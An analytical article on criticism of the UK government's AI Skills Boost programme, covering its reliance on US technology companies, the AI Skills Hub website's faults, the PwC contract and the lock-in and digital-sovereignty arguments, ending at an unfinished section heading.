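# Criticism of the UK AI Skills Boost programme's reliance on US technology companies

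## The programme and its critics

AI Skills Boost is a joint programme of the UK government and industry that aims to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030. On 28 January 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the ministry in charge, offered every adult in the UK a set of free short online courses. Technology companies, most of them American, made the courses. Within two weeks a group of academics and campaigners published two articles against the scheme. They objected mainly to the reliance on American firms, but also to the narrowness of the teaching and to the website people use to access it.

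### Courses, badge and website

The courses teach people to use simple AI tools at work. The UK government's launch press release, *Free AI training for all*, gives drafting text, creating content and administrative tasks as examples, and puts the shortest course at under 20 minutes. The longest take about a day, according to the small-business network Enterprise Nation. There were 14 free modules at launch, according to The Independent's *How to sign up for the UK government's free AI courses scheme* (2026).

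Unlike the other courses, these 14 offer a government-backed virtual badge. Skills England, the public body that shapes training policy in England, listed six basic skills for using AI at work and checked the courses against the list. Under its *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* (2026), anyone who completes a course covering all six skills receives the badge. The benchmark formally applies only to England, but adults anywhere in the UK can take the courses.

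Smith (2026), the chair of Skills England, recommended the badge for CVs and social media in the blog post *AI Skills Boost* and described it as confirmation that the holder has learned all the foundation skills. That description is generous, because Skills England checked what the courses contain, and learners earn a badge by finishing one. An employer who sees the badge therefore learns what material an applicant has covered, but less about what the applicant can do.

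The AI Skills Hub website carries the badged courses and much else. PwC, the accountancy and consulting firm, built it with Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. In January, PwC UK (2026) counted more than 660 courses on the site from many providers, some of which charge. A flyer from the AI Skills Hub (2026) also advertises personal course recommendations, data on demand for skills, and events.

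People easily confuse the two names, and ministers have not made the distinction clearer. A minister told MPs in a written answer of June 2026 that the Hub "hosts" AI Skills Boost (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But the programme extends beyond the site. The one million completed courses that ministers announced at the launch include training that partner companies gave to their own staff and customers (UK government, *AI Skills Boost*, 2026). Even the partners' quotations in the launch press release refer to an "AI Skills Portal", an "AI Upskilling Partnership" and an "AI Skills Taskforce".

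An out-of-date course among the Hub's hundreds of listings is a fault in the website, and is only weak evidence against the 14 courses that Skills England checked. The nationality of the companies behind those 14 courses is a separate issue, which better website maintenance would not change.

### From 7.5 million to 10 million

On 9 June 2025, during London Tech Week, the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a partnership with industry to train 7.5 million workers, about a fifth of the workforce, by 2030. The programme was not yet called AI Skills Boost. Eleven companies signed up and promised to make free training materials widely available to workers over five years. According to the UK government's *PM launches national skills drive to unlock opportunities for young people*, the training would focus on using chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the large language models behind them, to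 raise productivity. Critics attacked this emphasis on operating tools the following winter.

The Hub began as a separate, more modest project. *Innovate UK partners with PwC to launch new AI Skills Hub* (2025), a news item of 20 June on the trade site Consultancy.uk, described a platform for four sectors: agriculture and food processing; construction; the creative industries; and transport, logistics and warehousing. It was meant to help employers in those sectors find training and fill shortages, and nobody yet presented it as training for the whole adult population.

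The pledge and the website came together on 28 January 2026. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, announced the free courses on a revamped Hub and raised the target from 7.5 million to 10 million workers, a change that the UK government's *AI Skills Boost explainer* (2026) also records. The new figure amounts to nearly a third of the workforce and includes at least two million employees of small and medium-sized firms. (PwC's own press release of the same day still gave the old target.)

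Ministers described the scheme as the biggest targeted training programme since the founding of the Open University, Britain's distance-learning university. In a footnote, they based this claim on a comparison between the 10 million workers they hoped to reach and the roughly two million people who hold Open University degrees. The comparison shows the scale of the ambition but not the depth of the training, since a degree takes years and some of the new courses take less than an hour.

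### The partners

By January 2026 the government listed 25 partners. The table sorts them by type and by when they joined.

| Type | Founding partners, June 2025 | Additional partners, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US technology firms | Amazon, Google, IBM, Intuit, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAS | Cisco, Cognizant, Pax8 |
| UK firms | Barclays, BT, Sage | Multiverse, PwC UK (delivery partner) |
| Other international firms | Accenture | |
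| Business bodies | | British Chambers of Commerce, Confederation of British Industry (CBI), Federation of Small Businesses, Institute of Directors, techUK |
| Public bodies | | Department for Education, Department for Work and Pensions, Local Government Association, NHS |

Ten of the 25 partners are American technology firms, as were seven of the 11 founders. Companies supply the teaching, while most of the business and public bodies that joined in January bring an audience. The CBI spoke of pointing its members towards resources, and the Local Government Association of encouraging residents and council staff to take the foundational courses. Phil Smith of Skills England named Accenture, Google, IBM and Microsoft among the major companies that had developed the courses. The last three are American. Accenture, a consultancy, has its headquarters in Dublin and its shares are listed in New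 York, so it is arguable whether it counts as a US company.

### Two articles from one group

The best-known attack on the programme is *The UK government's AI skills programme betrays UK workers*, an opinion piece by ten outside contributors published in Computer Weekly. It does not state the magazine's own position, and the magazine's news report on the launch, *UK government signs more partners to boost AI skills across the country*, contained no criticism. The opinion piece dates from early February 2026, since it places the launch "last month" and a stored copy exists from 8 February.

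Five of the ten co-authors work on data and AI in public life. Tania Duarte founded We and AI, a non-profit that promotes AI literacy. Elinor Carmi is an academic at City St George's in London, Mark Wong at Glasgow and Susan Oman at Sheffield. Tim Davies directs research at Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say in how institutions govern data and AI. The other five were Bruna Martins of Tecer Digital, Ismael Kherroubi Garcia of Kairoi, Steph Wright of Our AI Collective, Dylan Orchard of King's College London, and Cinzia Pusceddu, an independent researcher.

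Five signatories of the earlier piece, Duarte, Carmi, Wong, Oman and Davies, then wrote a second article without the others. *The Real Cost of the UK's 'Free AI Training for All'* (Carmi, Duarte and colleagues, 2026), published on the website Tech Policy Press on 10 February, makes a more political case, arguing that the free training harms democracy. One sentence, on the 14 courses coming exclusively from big US organisations, appears in both articles almost word for word. Because the same five people signed both, the articles are not independent opinions where they agree.

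Between them the articles make six main complaints.

- The programme deepens the UK's dependence on American technology companies while ministers say they want the country to make AI and not merely take it.
- Companies that teach the public on their own platforms are recruiting customers who will later find it hard to leave.
- Lessons in operating AI tools take the place of lessons in when to question them or do without them.
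- The Hub lists courses that are old, missing, expensive or wrong about UK law, with little sign of quality control.
- The government paid PwC a reported £4.1 million for what amounts to a page of links to existing material.
- Ministers have drawn the companies so close that the public loses its say over how, or whether, the country adopts AI.

Anyone can check the complaint about the Hub's listings by looking at the website, but not the complaints about dependence and democracy, which are predictions about how the training will affect the country over years.

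FE Week, a newspaper for further education colleges, quoted a critic with no part in either article who shared the group's concerns about price and design. The critic found that users reached requests for payment within a few clicks, and feared the scheme would prove "more of a rebrand than a step change".

Some of the ten also have an interest in the outcome. Both articles call for support for independent AI literacy programmes, We and AI runs such programmes, and the Computer Weekly piece ends by inviting readers to send material to its resource hub. The companies on the other side have a far larger commercial interest. These interests don't show which side is right, but they do mean that the dispute is partly about who should teach and receive the money.

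Carmi and colleagues describe £187 million of public money as going to AI training, but in the June 2025 announcement that sum pays for TechFirst, a separate scheme covering school programmes, scholarships, doctoral research and support for regional businesses. The researchers also find it odd that a site for everyone singles out particular industries, including the creative industries, when users register. This is probably because the Hub began as a service for four sectors.

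### Three terms in the dispute

Digital sovereignty is a country's ability to control the technology and data it depends on, or to change supplier when it needs to. If a hospital keeps its patient records with a foreign cloud company, the country has sovereignty over them to the extent that it decides who may read them and could move them elsewhere without closing wards. The ten-author article in Computer Weekly cites Microsoft's admission that US authorities can compel access to data held by American cloud providers, wherever it is stored.

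Ministers accept the aim of relying less on overseas technology. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, used language very similar to the critics' when he said in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) that "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas." Ministers and critics disagree over whether a short course on an American company's platform has any bearing on that aim.

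Lock-in occurs when habits, skills, contracts or technical ties make it hard to leave a supplier. If an office has used one company's spreadsheet software for ten years, a rival product may be cheaper, but switching would mean retraining staff and converting files. Carmi and colleagues argue that technology companies seek lock-in, citing a slide from US court documents about Google's efforts to get its software into schools that refers to winning loyalty early and "potentially for life". The slide is good evidence of what Google wanted from children who would use its products for years, but weaker evidence about adults who spend 20 minutes or a day on a course.

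Critical AI literacy is the ability to understand, question, negotiate or refuse uses of AI, as well as to operate AI tools. If a manager asks staff to sort job applications with a chatbot, an employee with operating skills can write a clear instruction and spot an obvious mistake in the result. One with critical AI literacy can also ask whether the chatbot treats some applicants unfairly, what rights those applicants have, and whether the firm should use it for this task. Carmi, Duarte and others called for this kind of teaching in an open letter to the government in July 2025, six months before the launch. The two kinds of teaching overlap, since one of Skills England's six skills is understanding the risks and consequences of AI, but the critics want teaching to go further than that.

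### Who runs the programme now

The ministers who launched AI Skills Boost have mostly gone. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, dismissed Kendall and abolished DSIT, as Privacy Laws & Business reported in *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy moves to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, and science and innovation move to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The document does not mention AI Skills Boost. Privacy Laws & Business listed "digital inclusion and skills" among the duties of the enlarged culture department, so it is somewhat unclear which department is now responsible for the programme.

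The Cabinet Office is nonetheless the most likely home. Narayan, who was already AI minister under Starmer, now works from there, and Eichler (2026) reported in *Government urged to invest in community AI literacy* that Burnham had raised the post to Cabinet level. The Cabinet Office has also led the announcements of new AI training since the summer. It issued *Barnsley residents to get practical AI training* (2026) with the Department for Work and Pensions in August, and *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders* (2026) with the new business department in November.

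The November announcement awarded more than £800,000 from an AI Upskilling Challenge Fund, which DSIT had planned before its abolition. The UK government's *Faster care for patients, less admin for NHS staff* describes the fund as building on the work to equip 10 million workers. The money goes to four projects in Barnsley, South Yorkshire, run by a local college and three smaller training or technology providers. None of the four organisations is among the programme's 25 partners.

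## What checks of the courses and the website found

### Who made the 14 badged courses

Both critical articles state that all 14 badged courses come from big US organisations. Neither lists the courses, and press coverage of the launch named only a few. No full list has turned up, so the origin of most of the 14 remains uncertain. But at least one almost certainly comes from elsewhere, which would make the claim false.

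*Get free government-backed AI training for your business* (Wattanajantra, 2026) appeared on the blog of Sage, an accounting software company based in Newcastle, on 30 January, two days after the launch and before either article appeared. It says that Sage contributed a course called AI Fundamentals for Business, that the course was among the "recommended foundational options" on the Hub, and that completing the selected courses earned a badge. *AI Skills Hub*, a hostile review of the website by the consultancy Content Design London, quotes the phrase "14 recommended courses" from the Hub's page on AI Skills Boost. Sage's chief executive also mentioned the course in the UK government's launch press release. Together, these sources strongly suggest that Sage's course was one of the 14, though none of them shows Sage's name on the list.

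Accenture, the Dublin-based consultancy, may be a second exception. *Free AI classes now open to every UK adult* (Wade, 2026) was published on launch day by the personal finance company thinkmoney. It lists one course each from Accenture, Google, IBM and Microsoft, the same four companies that Smith named as course makers. Wade doesn't say outright that all four courses carry the badge, but the match with Smith's list makes it likely. The table shows what is known about these courses and Sage's.

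| Course | Provider | Home country | Length | Tied to one product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fundamentals for Business | Sage | UK | Not known | Sage describes general business scenarios |
| Digital Skills: Artificial Intelligence | Accenture | Ireland (headquarters) | About 6 hours over 3 weeks | No product in the outline |
| Introduction to Generative AI | Google | US | Not known | Not known |
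| Getting started with AI | IBM | US | Not known | Not known |
| Learn AI for Business Success | Microsoft and Founderz | US and Spain | "A few hours" | Not known |

Even the Microsoft course has a European co-author, Founderz, an online business school in Barcelona. About nine courses remain unidentified. The Independent reported that Amazon, Google and Microsoft helped to build the set, so American companies probably made most of it. "Mostly American" would therefore have been a fair description, and would have supported the critics' argument nearly as well as "exclusively".

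*AI Skills Hub risks 'copy and paste of past failure'* (Patel, 2026), an FE Week article, named three free beginner courses to which the Hub directed visitors, but did not say whether they carried the badge. One was Amazon's Introduction to Generative AI, which has the same title as the Google course on Wade's list. Both companies may have a course with that name, or one of the writers may have mixed up the companies. Another was Gemini for Google Workspace, which is plainly about a product, the AI assistant in Google's office software. The last was Mathematics of Machine Learning from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. It probably has no badge, because a mathematics course is unlikely to cover practical skills such as writing prompts.

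### Whether the courses teach products

According to the articles, the 14 courses also involve "promoting and training on their platforms". This could mean that the lessons teach the company's AI tools, or only that people take them on the company's website. There is little evidence for the first meaning, because few of the courses can be identified.

According to Accenture's *Digital Skills* page, the company's course spends a week on what AI is and where it came from, a week on its effects on industries and a week on adapting one's own skills. The outline includes the ethics of responsible AI and names no product. The course is on FutureLearn, a course platform that the Open University founded, rather than on an Accenture website.

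Skills England requires badged courses to teach skills that include writing prompts and automating routine tasks, but Accenture's outline mentions no practice in either. The lessons may cover more than the outline, Skills England may have applied its benchmark loosely, or the badge may belong to another Accenture course. The introductory video's claim that AI will displace 75 million jobs and may create 133 million is out of date. It comes from a 2018 World Economic Forum forecast for the years up to 2022.

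Companies decide how long to offer their courses, including those the government endorses. Accenture planned to withdraw its course from FutureLearn on 5 November 2026, nine months after the UK launch. More than 208,000 people had enrolled on it, and those who enrolled before the withdrawal date have a year to finish.

Sage and Founderz, by contrast, teach on their own websites. Founderz's *AI Skills 4 SMBs* promotes the course that Founderz made with Microsoft to small firms. It cites figures from Microsoft's own annual survey of work, such as the 79% of small-business leaders who said they need AI to stay competitive. Sage, a British firm, uses the programme to advertise itself much as the critics say the American firms do. Its blog post recommends the free course and, a few paragraphs later, describes how a food company used Sage's AI product to get paid up to seven days sooner.

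Sage also offers a badged course called *AI Basics in 30 Days*, which may not be one of the original 14. Its undated outline lists daily lessons of 10 to 15 minutes, five to seven and a half hours in all, on safety, prompts, marketing, administration, dealing with customers and using data. The outline names no product. Learners must pass five short quizzes, one at the end of each part, to get the AI Skills Boost badge. So at least one badge now requires some test of knowledge, although a light one.

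### The courses that charge

FE Week came closest to a systematic check of the wider catalogue. Patel reported that in launch week the newspaper went through the Hub's list of more than 590 courses and found that about 60% charged a fee. Microsoft, Google and Amazon hosted 137 of the courses, and all but four of those were free.

Patel didn't calculate the rate for the other providers, but the figures allow an estimate. Sixty per cent of 590 is about 354 paid courses. The three American companies offered four of these, which leaves about 350 among the other 453 or so courses on the list. Other providers therefore charged for roughly 77% of their courses, compared with 3% for the American companies. FE Week rounded its numbers, so the 77% could be a few points out, but rounding couldn't plausibly account for the difference.

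So the complaint about hidden costs applies mainly to providers other than the largest US firms. FE Week didn't break these other providers down by country, and some may also be American. They range from small training companies to universities, and their courses from 20-minute modules to full master's degrees. Nobody would expect a master's degree to be free, and a count that gives it the same weight as a short video is a poor guide to what a typical visitor would pay.

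*AI Skills Hub*, a post on the electric-car website evinfo.info, describes one visit to the scheme's website, made after the writer heard Kendall announce the scheme on the radio. It asked about the writer's skills and industry, then recommended an AI film-making masterclass for £750 and an AI advertising course for £590. Neither came from a big technology company. This is a single attempt by an annoyed writer, but it fits the FE Week count.

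Sue Pember, policy lead at the adult education network HOLEX, warned in Patel's article that the Hub could become "a marketing tool for selling high-cost courses". She also found the platform hard to navigate and could not tell how the courses related to national digital skills standards. Eastern Eye's *Government offers free AI training courses to UK workers* was more favourable and described the courses behind a paywall as subsidised, but it doesn't give the source or size of the subsidy.

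The Computer Weekly article, by ten writers, gives the same 60% figure and says, without giving an example, that some courses marked as free also charge. It calls the result a "deceptive funnel" for paid training. Ministers promised free training for all, and the 14 badged courses were free. Wade's guide explained on launch day that more advanced courses on the Hub carried a fee, but the headline of the government's press release did not mention this.

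These findings don't rebut the critics' argument about lock-in. A company that earns its money from software subscriptions has good reason to give training away, so free courses from Microsoft, Google and Amazon are to be expected if the critics are right. But the critics can't blame the same companies for both lock-in and fees, because the complaint about fees is largely about the smaller sellers in the catalogue.

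### A lesson in American law

The best-documented error on the Hub concerns a one-hour course on AI and intellectual property. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who campaigns against AI companies' unlicensed use of creative work, noticed the error shortly after the launch. Lovelace reported it the same day in *UK government is embroiled in controversy over flagship AI training hub*, for the newsletter Charting Gen AI.

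The course taught "fair use", a doctrine in US copyright law that lets people copy protected work without permission in some circumstances. One page told learners that AI models may generate content that counts as fair use. Another mentioned countless disputes over fair use without saying they took place in the US, and a pop-up listed the four factors that US courts weigh.

The UK has no fair use doctrine, only a narrower set of exceptions called fair dealing, which covers listed purposes such as criticism, quotation, parody and news reporting. A UK defendant must first show that the use fits one of these purposes, whereas a US court can weigh the four fair use factors for almost any kind of use. A UK employee who relied on the course might therefore copy something that would be defensible in the US but unlawful in the UK.

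Lovelace asked DSIT that afternoon why a course for UK adults taught US law. Shortly afterwards the course disappeared from the Hub, and its address led to a "page not found" message. Lovelace had also contacted the provider, VinciWorks, a London e-learning company. Its marketing chief, Shmuli Goldberg, replied that VinciWorks had no connection or contract with the Hub and that nobody had consulted the company before listing its material. Goldberg said that VinciWorks had written the course for a global audience, not for the UK, and had changed the module to make clear that fair use is an American doctrine.

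Lovelace put this to DSIT and asked whether the department or PwC was responsible for the site, and whether DSIT had reviewed any content before the launch. The department replied that it took accuracy seriously and had temporarily removed the course for review "in line with our framework". The published reply does not answer the other two questions.

Goldberg also said that the Hub had used the course "without permission". Lovelace concluded that someone had infringed the company's copyright, but that is less certain. Goldberg describes the module as "linked from" the Hub, and FE Week found that many of the Hub's entries sent people to providers' own platforms. A website doesn't normally need permission to link to material that the copyright owner has already made public online. If the Hub only linked to the course, it was careless and discourteous but probably didn't break the law.

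The episode is strong evidence that nobody checked this course properly before listing it. A reviewer with a basic knowledge of UK copyright would have caught the mistake, and an email to VinciWorks would have confirmed that the course was not meant for Britain. VinciWorks had no contract with the site, which also counts against the suggestion in Computer Weekly that the Hub might be an "affiliate list", a term for links that earn a commission.

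The Computer Weekly piece says that many courses are irrelevant to the UK, and Carmi and colleagues write of courses with many inaccuracies about UK law. Both give only this one example, so it is unclear how often such mistakes occurred. No one has shown that VinciWorks, a London firm, was among the companies behind the badged courses. The example is therefore much stronger evidence of poor quality control than of dependence on US companies.

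### Missing and outdated courses

According to a summary on evinfo.info, The Daily Telegraph reported that the Hub also advertised courses that didn't exist or that nobody could complete, some that were more than two decades old, and some that required people to attend workshops in rural Canada. The original article has proved hard to trace. The Conservatives, then in opposition, called the site "embarrassing" and a waste of taxpayers' money.

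A listing for a workshop in rural Canada is useless to nearly everyone in Britain. As with the VinciWorks course, someone seems to have added it because it concerned AI, without asking whether it suited people in the UK. A course's age is a less reliable sign of trouble. A 20-year-old lecture on the mathematics behind machine learning could still be sound, but a guide to AI tools from the same year would be worthless, and it is unclear from the summary which kind the Telegraph found.

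The critical articles make similar claims. The Computer Weekly article refers to courses that are ten years old or don't exist, and to "poor quality AI slop". Carmi and colleagues say that the Hub "reportedly" has fake courses, which suggests that they were repeating press coverage. These claims should not count as separate confirmations of what the Telegraph found. None of these accounts gives the number of faulty listings among the 590 or so in the catalogue. The published evidence is consistent with a dozen, which would be an ordinary maintenance problem, or with a hundred, which would mean that visitors could hardly trust the catalogue.

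According to Computer Weekly, Skills England had compared only 14 of the site's 595 courses with its benchmark, or just over 2%. The government never claimed to have benchmarked the rest, but the Hub presented all of them under the same government backing, and only a small badge marked the ones Skills England had checked.

### The website's design

Content Design London invited people on LinkedIn to join a group critique of the website, which led to a scathing review. The participants worked on web content for employers including the BBC, Citizens Advice, the University of Manchester and the Greater London Authority.

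Many of the complaints are about basic confusion. A Google search for the Hub brought up several competing government pages. The main page had one name for the service in its address and another in its heading, so a BBC designer could not tell whether it was called Skills Boost or Skills Hub. The service was described as having something for everyone, but the text was aimed at workers in small and medium-sized firms, and the registration form included questions about particular sectors. One participant noted that the page didn't explain what people would learn or what they would be able to do afterwards. Another mistook company logos for buttons, and an important link looked like part of a picture.

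The reviewer, a former government employee, recalled a rule from that job that anyone who found ten errors on a page should stop and send it back. The reviewer found ten on the AI Skills Boost page within three minutes. Some are matters of taste, such as the music on a video or the phrase "on a mission". Others would make the page harder to use, including centred text that is hard to read and large purple phrases that draw the eye from place to place.

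The review's most serious accusation is about accessibility, but it gives this accusation the least support. It says that no government site should go live with so many accessibility needs unmet and calls the result "utterly shameful", but treats the point as too basic to discuss in detail. The clearest example comes from Laura Baines, a web editor at the University of Manchester, who noticed that the page had no proper heading structure and began with a fourth-level heading. Blind people often use software that reads a page aloud and lets them jump between headings, so headings in the wrong order make a page harder to navigate. Centred text and distracting background colours can also make reading harder for people with dyslexia or poor sight. UK public bodies have a legal duty to make their websites accessible, so a full audit would have been valuable, but Content Design London didn't publish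 one, and nobody in the crit reported testing the site with disabled users.

Experienced designers can spot such faults quickly, and several were independently confused by the same things, especially the two names. But they had volunteered to criticise a site that people were already mocking, and they didn't watch members of the public use it. Wade, who did sign up for the courses, called the process straightforward and finished in under five minutes, so a determined person could register despite the site's faults.

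The reviewer also asserts that a machine wrote the site, and Kalam makes the same guess in *The UK paid £4.1 million for a bookmarks site*, both judging by the site's appearance. The reviewer proposes a single page with links to the 14 courses, says a content designer could have produced it in a morning, and concludes that the government spent millions on something that should have cost thousands. That page would be a good design for the badged courses alone, but the cost estimate leaves out the hundreds of other courses, the user accounts and everything else in PwC's contract.

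### What the PwC contract paid for

That contract was worth £4,148,645, excluding VAT, according to an award notice from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI, 2025) that has been public since January 2025. Carmi and colleagues, however, write that the precise amount is unknown because "there is no transparency on this". UKRI, the public body that distributes government research money, awarded the contract through Innovate UK, which is part of UKRI.

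Press reports give the sum as either £4.1 million or £4.2 million. The lower figure is the value of the award, given to one decimal place. The higher figure, which Lovelace used, probably comes from the invitation to bid, in which UKRI (2024) estimated the value at £4,166,666.67, or £5 million with 20% VAT. PwC's winning price was about £18,000 below that estimate. Bidders had little reason to go much lower, because price counted for 15% of the score and quality for 85%.

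The notice also includes an optional extension of up to a year at £822,522, which would bring the total to just under £5 million before VAT. UKRI's entry on Contracts Finder, a government website that lists public contracts, gives the main contract's dates as 17 December 2024 to 31 March 2026, about 15 months rather than the 18 planned in the invitation. The notices don't record whether UKRI took up the extension.

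UKRI signed the contract six months before Starmer announced the partnership with technology companies and more than a year before Kendall offered free training to every adult. It was buying a service for businesses under BridgeAI, an Innovate UK programme that encourages companies to adopt AI. The £4.1 million did not pay for the 14 badged courses, which companies supplied.

In addition to the website, UKRI wanted the supplier to catalogue training providers and their material, analyse gaps in the available training, ask employers what they needed, and encourage a more diverse workforce. The supplier also had to keep an existing framework of AI skills for business up to date and coordinate with related government projects. PwC published some of its research for UKRI in *Innovate UK Launches AI Skills Hub to turbocharge growth in critical industries* (2025), which reported that more than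 73% of employers in the Hub's four original sectors had skills shortages in areas such as AI systems and AI ethics. Only 17.3% named employee resistance as an obstacle to training. Cost and the difficulty of finding the right course were bigger problems.

The Computer Weekly piece is inaccurate in saying that the Hub cost £4.1 million "to build", because that price also covered research and cataloguing. But the critics have a fair complaint about transparency. The notices don't split the price between the three, so nobody outside UKRI and PwC can say whether the website was good value. The most visible fault was in the catalogue, which included a listing for a course that doesn't exist. If a systematic archive of training was one of the main things UKRI paid for, that listing is a failure to deliver it.

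PwC's press release says the Hub will "open new markets for training providers and create sales channels for AI technology partners", which supports the critics' case more than the price does. UKRI had also asked for a hub that would become self-sustaining, which implies income from sources other than the taxpayer. The commercial listings that Pember and the Computer Weekly writers objected to were therefore planned from the start. A marketplace may have made sense for construction firms and hauliers with training budgets, but it became a problem when ministers promoted the same site to all adults and advertised it as free.

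The Computer Weekly writers also say that UKRI chose PwC over "proven national data, AI and digital skills providers who tendered", and they want an investigation. Their claim is plausible, but the public record supports only part of it and can't confirm the rest. UKRI received 11 bids in an open competition, so ten bidders lost. It had also noted that the contract might suit small and medium-sized firms, and PwC is a large one. However, the award notice doesn't include the losing bidders' names or any scores. The writers work in this field and may well know who bid, but they don't name anyone. Nothing in the notices suggests that UKRI broke its own rules.

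### A replacement website

DSIT's most substantial response to the Hub's problems was to look for a new site. It began sounding out suppliers on 5 June 2026 and invited bids in August, still under its own name, although Burnham had abolished the department in July. DSIT's *Invitation to Tender* (2026) calls for one lead supplier to design, build and run a single platform that merges AI Skills Boost with the AI Skills Hub. That would end the confusion that the two names had caused the designers on LinkedIn.

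The specification covers most of the other complaints about the website. The supplier must make the site accessible, check the quality of courses and providers, review content, keep the catalogue up to date and match courses to an agreed framework of AI skills. DSIT doesn't mention the critics or admit any fault, and any competent specification would include some of these items. But DSIT began looking for a replacement less than five months after relaunching the website, which suggests it wasn't satisfied with it.

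DSIT expected to pay up to £1.5 million, excluding VAT, for a contract from October 2026 to the end of March 2029. That is a little over a third of the value of PwC's contract, for a period about twice as long. The comparison is rough, because PwC also carried out research and started a catalogue from nothing, while the new supplier will inherit one. But it is better evidence on value for money than guesses based on the site's looks. It suggests the government now thinks it can get a better website, with quality control, for much less than it paid the first time. It also suggests a working version costs far more than the few thousand pounds Content Design London had in mind.

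In September 2026, a month before work was due to start, the public record of the tender still showed no winner. Whoever wins the new contract, the companies that make the badged courses would keep control of them. The supplier would select, check and present training, and the specification has no requirement about where the course makers should come from.

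## The argument that the programme weakens UK digital sovereignty

The ten writers in Computer Weekly argue that AI Skills Boost makes the UK more dependent on American technology while ministers promise the opposite. They don't set the argument out in order, but it needs five things to be true:

1. Courses made by technology companies teach people to use those companies' tools.
2. People who take the courses, and their employers, go on to adopt the same tools.
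3. Money and data then flow to American firms.
4. British AI firms lose customers and skilled staff.
5. The government loses control over technology that the country needs.

American firms receive money and data when British people use their products. It is much less certain that a short free course changes how many people use them, and the writers offer almost no evidence on this.

### What Kendall said

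The writers accuse Liz Kendall of contradicting herself in her launch speech by warning against depending on other countries for AI and then saying that the UK's strategy was to adopt existing technology from overseas. The transcript, *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* (Kendall, 2026), supports their account of the warning. She called AI "far too important a technology to depend entirely on other countries" and singled out defence, financial services and healthcare.

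She did not say the second half. She then said that Britain shouldn't try to outbuild the US or China in data centres and should concentrate on winning the race to adopt AI, but she didn't mention where the technology would come from. The writers' inference is reasonable, since most of the AI tools a British office could adopt are American, but they present it as her own statement. They also leave out her promise to "buy British wherever we can" and her plans for the Sovereign AI Unit, a government body that invests in UK companies.

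The writers also say the programme goes against the aim of making the UK "an AI maker, not an AI taker", which they attribute to a new action plan. The phrase comes from the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025, a year before the launch. It does not appear in the progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), which ministers published the day after Kendall's speech.

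In the original plan, being a maker meant having national champions in critical parts of the AI industry and being a good partner to companies that build the most advanced systems. The plan also called for a hard push for AI adoption across the economy, so ministers wanted both from the beginning. The two goals are compatible in principle, because a country can have strong AI companies in some fields while most of its office workers use foreign chatbots. They conflict only if using the foreign products deprives British companies of customers, staff or investment.

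### The comparison with France

The Computer Weekly article contrasts Kendall's speech with an announcement by President Macron that the French government would phase out its dependence on big US technology companies. *French government to replace Zoom and Teams with home-grown Visio platform* (Rose, 2026) reports that the announcement came from David Amiel, the minister for the civil service, and covered only video calls. State services would replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with Visio, a state-developed system that 40,000 civil servants already used. The Next Web (2026) reported that every department would have to use Visio by default by 2027, and that the state would then let its licences for outside systems lapse.

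France went further in April, when DINUM (2026), the French state's digital directorate, announced that it would move its own computers from Windows to the open-source system Linux and that the state as a whole would aim to rely less on technology from outside Europe. heise online's *France's plan* reported that each ministry had until the autumn to produce its own plan, which had to cover AI systems, databases and antivirus software. The writers had therefore described the direction of French policy correctly, if a little early. Progress is slow, however. In July 2026 an inquiry by the French National Assembly found that ministries bought their specialist applications mainly from French suppliers but still depended on three American companies, including Microsoft, for the underlying software.

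All of this concerns the software that French civil servants use. The British equivalent would be a decision about what software the UK government buys, and AI Skills Boost involves no such decision. The government could drop either Teams or the courses and keep the other.

Some MPs share the writers' worries about government purchasing. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said in a report that the government was "worryingly comfortable" with its reliance on a few large suppliers, according to a July 2026 House of Lords Library briefing. The committee wanted a clear strategy stating where the UK most needs to control its own technology. The UK still has no overall strategy for digital sovereignty, although it has plans for particular technologies, including AI.

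### Whether a course creates a customer

Most employees don't choose their office software. An employer that already pays for Microsoft 365 will probably add Microsoft's AI assistant, no matter who taught its staff to write prompts. In such offices, the course adds little to the existing dependence on Microsoft.

Sole traders and small firms have more freedom. Blair McDougall, then a business minister, told MPs in July that AI use was widespread but often shallow, with many people still experimenting (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). A government-backed course could easily steer someone who is still experimenting towards one company's product. This is the most plausible version of the critics' claim, but neither critical article has figures on what learners used or bought afterwards, and both appeared too soon after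 the launch for anyone to have collected them.

Carmi and colleagues rely on the Google slide about winning loyalty early. According to *Google chromebook education expansion court filings*, a copy of a report by The Verge, a 2020 Google presentation took the slide's wording from a 2017 New York Times article and repeated it several times. The presentation also cited a study on how the laptop brands that schools use influence later purchases.

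Google's own wording was nearly as blunt in another slide, which NBC News had reported. Starry Hope's *Google Sees Chromebooks in Schools as a 'Pipeline of Future Users'* takes its title from that slide. Starry Hope, a website about Chromebooks, acknowledges that it profits when people buy them. Google says the documents misrepresent its work in schools. In any case, a company's hopes for a sales strategy don't show how many pupils kept using its products.

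Pupils also accumulate more data than adults who take a short course. Over several years, a pupil fills a Google account with essays, photographs and contacts, which are inconvenient to move to another service.

Official bodies have given similar explanations for lock-in. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said that public bodies are tied to their suppliers by the cost of leaving long contracts, technical complexity, proprietary technology and awkward data formats. EUISS (2025), the EU's foreign and security policy institute, attributed the dominance of US cloud companies to economies of scale, network effects (a service becomes more valuable as more people use it) and the huge initial investment a rival would need. None of these causes depends on who trained the user, though trained staff could add to the cost of leaving.

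Chatbot skills also transfer unusually well. Someone who has learned to give clear instructions, supply an example and check the answer for mistakes on Microsoft's chatbot can do the same on a rival's within minutes. McDougall said a new AI apprenticeship teaches people how to work with AI "rather than how to use a particular model". The same would be true of a beginner's course that covered general skills.

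It would be less true of a course on the AI features in one company's office software. Those features work on emails, files and calendars that the company already holds, so each new habit makes it slightly harder to switch to another supplier. The clearest example is Gemini for Google Workspace, one of the courses the Hub directed beginners to. The lock-in argument is therefore strong for product courses but weak for general ones, and too few of the 14 badged courses are known to say which kind is more common.

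### Do AI companies need the users?

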